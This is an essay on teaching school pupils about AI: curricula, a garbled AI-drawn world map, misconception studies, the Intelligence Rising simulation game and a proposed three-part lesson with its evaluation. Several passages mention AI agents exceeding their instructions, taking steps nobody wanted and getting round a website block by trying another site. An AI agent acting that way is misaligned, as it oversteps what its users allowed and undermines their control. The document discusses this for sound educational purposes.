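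The OECD and European Union's *Empowering learners for the age of AI* (2026), published in June, gives schools in Europe a common reference. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, its nineteen competences fall into four groups, which cover engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools* summarises its definition of AI literacy as the knowledge, skills and attitudes to understand how AI systems work, judge what they produce and use them responsibly and creatively.

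Neither that definition nor the four headings mention AGI, initiative or the pace of progress, so whether pupils learn about them depends on the detailed competences and on their teacher. "Managing AI" could mean deciding which homework to give a chatbot, or supervising an agent for an afternoon and working out when to interrupt it. The second would teach pupils much more about initiative.

The school district of Charleston County, South Carolina, began training its teachers and older students about AI in the 2026 school year. *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) reports that the district has 50,000 students and wrote its AI policy with AI for Education, an organisation that trains teachers. The student course presents familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, and shows that the chatbot may invent studies. It tells students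 to verify every fact and not to share personal information.

This is useful advice for using a chatbot, but it is narrower than Long and Magerko's list. Nothing in Gecker and Bynum's account of the course concerns AGI, agents or how fast AI improves, though a news story wouldn't describe every lesson. Utah's much larger programme, which trained more than 7,000 teachers in a year, starts with how AI works and then covers bias, invented facts, ethics and privacy.

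Some advice for teachers does cover AGI. In Tech & Learning's *AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)*, Melanie Mitchell recommends explaining both what AI systems can do and "why we're not at AGI yet". The article also says that existing models match people only on "certain limited tasks", which is no longer a good description of the leading systems. But Mitchell's distinction between doing tasks and doing a whole job will last longer. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that hospitals would need no radiologists within five years, because AI was doing well on tests with X-ray images. Mitchell replies that a radiologist's job also involves deciding which tasks to do and how they fit together. A class could discuss how many of a radiologist's tasks AI can now do and why hospitals still employ radiologists.

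### A map with "Mail" in Africa

At the Charleston training session, the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool to create a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and had the word "Africa" where Libya should be. Dozens of other names were wrong or gibberish. The teachers gasped and laughed, and Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children "not to over trust these tools".

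Children sometimes trust AI systems too much. The middle-school girls whom Solyst and colleagues studied accepted more than half of ChatGPT's wrong answers. A ridiculous AI-generated map is a memorable way to show that a system can produce nonsense as confidently as it produces facts. The resulting advice to check anything important is sound whether AI is narrow or general and whether it improves slowly or quickly.

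Teachers have less control over what else pupils conclude. The map shows that the tool garbled the lettering in a picture, but the same product might well list every African country correctly in text. People sometimes let such a failure lower their opinion of a tool's other abilities, as Dreyfuss and Raux found when strange mistakes put parents off a helpful chatbot. A pupil who sees "Sopth" may therefore think less of the tool's help with chemistry.

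The demonstration could also suggest that the limit is permanent. One pupil might conclude that this tool's maps need checking, and another that AI can't draw maps. Both will give the same answer in a test that afternoon. But when a later version draws the map perfectly, the first pupil will still check it, while the second will have lost their only reason for caution and may trust everything. dvd thought professors' warnings about unreliable AI had contributed to students' doubts about progress, so lessons that show only AI's errors could have the same effect on younger pupils.

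The map demonstration probably teaches sound caution, but it may also teach a belief in fixed limits. Gecker and Bynum describe how an auditorium of teachers and principals reacted to it, but do not report measuring what children learned from it.

A small change would make the second lesson less likely. The teacher could save the map, enter the same prompt every term and pin the results up in a row. Pupils would see which errors disappeared, which remained and whether new ones appeared. dvd's exercise with GPT-2 had the same purpose, but pupils can remember last term's map. The teacher should also ask the tool to name the countries in text, so that pupils can see that one kind of failure is weak evidence of another.

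### Changing what pupils believe

Teachers would find it easier to correct misconceptions about AI if pupils held them loosely. Mertala and Fagerlund (2023), in *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that most do. They asked 195 pupils aged 12 and 13 what AI means, where it is, how it works and why people use it. The answers, which date from spring 2021, contained three kinds of misconception:

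- 35 pupils (18%) described AI as human-like. One called robots with AI a distinct "form of life".
- 12 pupils (6%) thought of a machine with knowledge or intelligence installed in advance.
- 10 pupils (5%) thought AI was something that people do in their own heads.

Mertala and Fagerlund called these misconceptions superficial because pupils rated their own knowledge of AI as low. This is fairly weak evidence, since only 75 of the 195 pupils chose one of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale, while 76 chose the middle. More importantly, nobody tried to change the pupils' minds, and someone who admits to knowing little about a subject can still go back to the same misconception after every lesson.

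We also learn little about the tool model from the study, even though human-like answers were about three times as common as answers about pre-installed knowledge. Mertala and Fagerlund judged answers against a definition of AI as machines that perform functions for which people need intelligence, so they would presumably have accepted a pupil's answer that AI is a program for one particular job. The belief in pre-installed knowledge comes closest to the tool model, since a machine that can never learn anything new can't improve.

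Pupils who build some AI themselves might come to see it as more of a tool. *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng, 2021) describes teaching 47 students aged 11 to 18, from schools with many low-income families, to program Amazon's voice assistant. The students met online for two and a half hours a day for five days. They built new Alexa functions, including a calculator, from blocks of code, and learned how a system that follows written rules differs from one that learns from data.

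The students rated Alexa on eight scales at the start of the second day and again at the end of the week. Their average rating of its intelligence rose from 5.6 to 6.0 out of 7, and they also felt closer to it. Both changes are unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the eight comparisons. There was no significant change in how alive, human-like, friendly, safe or trustworthy they rated it. They did use more computer science vocabulary when they explained AI.

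So the students learned how the machine worked without coming to see it as a mere object. Their average rating of its aliveness was already low, so there was little to correct. We also can't be sure that the programming caused the changes. Van Brummelen and colleagues describe no comparison group and no later retest, and the students had spent the first day chatting with Alexa before they gave their "before" ratings. Earlier research with young children who programmed robots is no clearer. One study they cite found that the children's language became more technical, while another found that their perspective became more psychological.

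Programming Alexa could even strengthen the assumption about initiative. A student who writes a calculator function decides in advance what Alexa will do when someone asks it to multiply. That was a good introduction to the voice assistants of 2021, but a person who uses an agent in 2026 mostly describes the result they want and leaves the steps to the system. Long and Magerko rightly call it foundational for children to recognise that AI is programmable, but students also need to know that a system may take steps that the person who programmed or instructed it didn't choose.

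Science teachers have another method, the refutation text. It states a common misconception, says directly that it is wrong, and then gives the correct explanation. An ordinary textbook skips the first two steps, so a reader can fit the new facts into the old belief without noticing the conflict, as Chi's theory of wrong categories would predict. Studies have generally found that refutation texts correct misconceptions better than texts that only explain the right answer. Much of that research is about questions with settled answers, such as why the seasons change.

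A refutation text on initiative might read: "Many people think an AI only does what someone has told it to do. This is not true of agents. A person sets the goal, but the agent chooses many of the steps, and some agents have taken steps that nobody wanted." The teacher could then work through a documented case. The same method works for the belief that an AI product can do only one kind of job, because pupils can test it in minutes. It works much less well for beliefs about the pace of progress. A teacher can refute the claim that AI hasn't improved since 2023, but not the claim that it will improve slowly from now on, because nobody yet knows whether that is false.

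### Ten years in an afternoon

Simulation games let people experience rapid change instead of reading about it. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game developed by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University, players usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. As in RAND's exercises, players manage the response to advanced AI, but the game covers a decade or more instead of a single crisis.

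Each turn of the game represents two years. A team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which shows what each discovery makes possible. The teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's, and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences, often by rolling dice. The top of the tree has two kinds of very advanced AI, an AGI that pursues goals as an agent and Drexler's comprehensive AI services. The game therefore allows for a future in which advanced AI remains a collection of services.

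*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game whose designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. Real progress then turned out closer to the game's version than to the designers' estimates.

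Their paper draws on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators compared notes and reported that players' beliefs can change a lot, and that playing made very powerful AI an acceptable topic in professional settings where it might otherwise be dismissed as speculation. Players usually began by worrying about privacy, disinformation and bias, and turned to catastrophic risks later. Players in government roles often reacted late, and some ministers were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were trying to automate jobs on a large scale. Players also resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future.

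These observations don't measure learning. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Players' shift in concern from privacy to catastrophe may come from the game itself, because its technology tree introduces more dangerous systems as play goes on. It is also hard to tell players' beliefs from their roles, since someone who takes AGI very seriously while playing a Chinese minister may just be playing the role well.

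The players weren't typical either. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many of them probably gave up the tool model long before the game, if they ever held it. A lively discussion afterwards also doesn't show what a player will believe three months later.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their claims about players "facilitator impressions" and mention a separate study with surveys and interviews. On its *Intelligence Rising* page, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also describes surveys before and after the game and promises publications "shortly". The team doesn't seem to have published those results by December 2026. They could show whether players with little knowledge of AI changed their expectations, and in which direction.

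Evaluating such a game is possible. Ding (2025), in *AI Odyssey*, evaluated a board game that teaches families about AI and reported encouraging results for both understanding and interest. The length of Intelligence Rising, however, would make it hard to use in schools. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it takes four or five hours, or about three in a shortened version, and Gruetzemacher said that attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

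### A lesson in three parts

A shorter lesson could cover the three assumptions one at a time. This would also show which ones pupils hold. The version below is for pupils aged about 15 to 18. Pupils answer all three questions before the first part, and each part takes half an hour.

| | Question before and after | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A shop buys an AI to answer customers' emails. What else could the same system do, what would it do badly, and how would you check? | Groups give one AI system six unrelated jobs, including the world map, and record what it gets right |
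| Initiative | Someone tells an AI agent to book the cheapest trip to Rome. What might it do before it finishes? | Pupils read an agent's log and mark each step as requested, implied or unrequested |
| Pace | Here are ten tasks that today's system fails or barely manages. How likely is next term's best system to succeed at each? | Pupils see answers to the same prompt from three different years, put them in order and discuss what changed |

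The questions ask for predictions because definitions are too easy to memorise. They also avoid hinting at the answer. Mertala and Fagerlund criticise an earlier study that asked children how one could teach a computer, because the question reveals that computers can be taught. For the same reason, the question about Rome doesn't ask whether the agent might do something unexpected.

The agent's log should be a real one that the teacher has saved, with personal details removed, so that the class doesn't depend on an agent misbehaving during the lesson. Most of the steps will be dull, such as opening a page or comparing two prices, but pupils can see from them that an agent makes dozens of small choices even when nothing goes wrong. One log in which the agent exceeded its instructions is enough to show that an agent doesn't always stop where the user would like.

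To test the parts separately, a school could randomly assign each pupil to start with one of them, and then put all three questions to everyone again. Those who started with range act as a comparison group for those who started with initiative or pace. The effect of a part is

effect = (change among pupils who took it) − (change among the other pupils).

Suppose pupils who took the part on range could name three other jobs for the email system beforehand and seven afterwards, while the other pupils went from three to four. The effect is then (7 − 3) − (4 − 3), or three extra jobs. Subtracting the other pupils' gain matters because pupils may get new ideas from answering the question twice or from a conversation at lunch.

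Three months later, pupils answer again with different examples, such as a bank instead of a shop. They take the other two parts only after this retest, to keep the comparison fair. If the effect has disappeared by then, the pupils have gone back to their old way of thinking. A single school would probably have too few pupils to detect a modest effect, so several schools would need to combine their results.

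The retest also makes it possible to mark the forecasts. The class gives the ten tasks to the best system then available, and each pupil's forecast gets a score of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the pupil gave and *o* is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A pupil who gave 80% to a task that the system then managed scores 0.04, while one who gave 30% scores 0.49. Saying 50% every time guarantees 0.25. Over ten tasks, pupils can see whether they expected too much or too little. The teacher should choose the tasks before knowing how they will turn out, and include some on which AI has barely improved, or the exercise will only be an advertisement for rapid progress.

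### When a correction goes too far

Critics could fairly object that such lessons would teach children a contested view of the future and call it literacy. Kestin and Soares have shown how easily an event can teach such a view. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard evening where Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human extinction, Kestin raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and none gave a lower one. This group also became more confident in its answers. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

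The newcomers may have moved closer to the truth, but an hour with an author and a moderator is not enough to know, and the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey had put the risk at 5%. Pupils may feel more pressure to agree than this audience did, because they have to be in class and their teacher grades them, whereas the audience chose to attend and answered anonymously. Intelligence Rising raises a similar concern, since one of its stated aims is to make very powerful AI "feel more plausible".

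The sample lesson avoids part of the problem by never asking when AGI will arrive or whether it will be dangerous. Its claims about range and initiative are about systems that pupils can test or whose logs they can read, and its forecasts go no further than next term. When pupils ask about the longer run, the teacher can present the possibilities in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (that progress could plateau, continue or speed up) and ask what evidence over the next year would favour each. Answers should be anonymous, and a pupil who expects a plateau should be able to get the same mark as one who expects AGI by graduation.

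The other risk is that pupils start to think of AI as a person instead of a tool. When a log shows an agent ignoring a restriction, a class may say that the agent got impatient or wanted to win. Long and Magerko describe research in which people rated a system as more intelligent when it explained a choice with "it seemed like something you would enjoy" than when it gave a similarity percentage. Teachers can reduce this effect by describing what happened, for instance that the agent tried a second website after the first one blocked it. Pupils can disagree about whether an AI can want anything and still make the same prediction about the agent's next step.

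The test should also check for this kind of overcorrection. Before and after the lesson, pupils could rate how alive, human-like and close to them the agent seems, much as Van Brummelen's students rated Alexa. If pupils who studied the log get better at predicting unrequested steps but also start to think the agent has feelings, the school should rewrite that part of the lesson before using it again. Likewise, a pupil who used to think the email system could only answer emails, and now thinks it can run the shop without anybody checking, would still make a bad plan.
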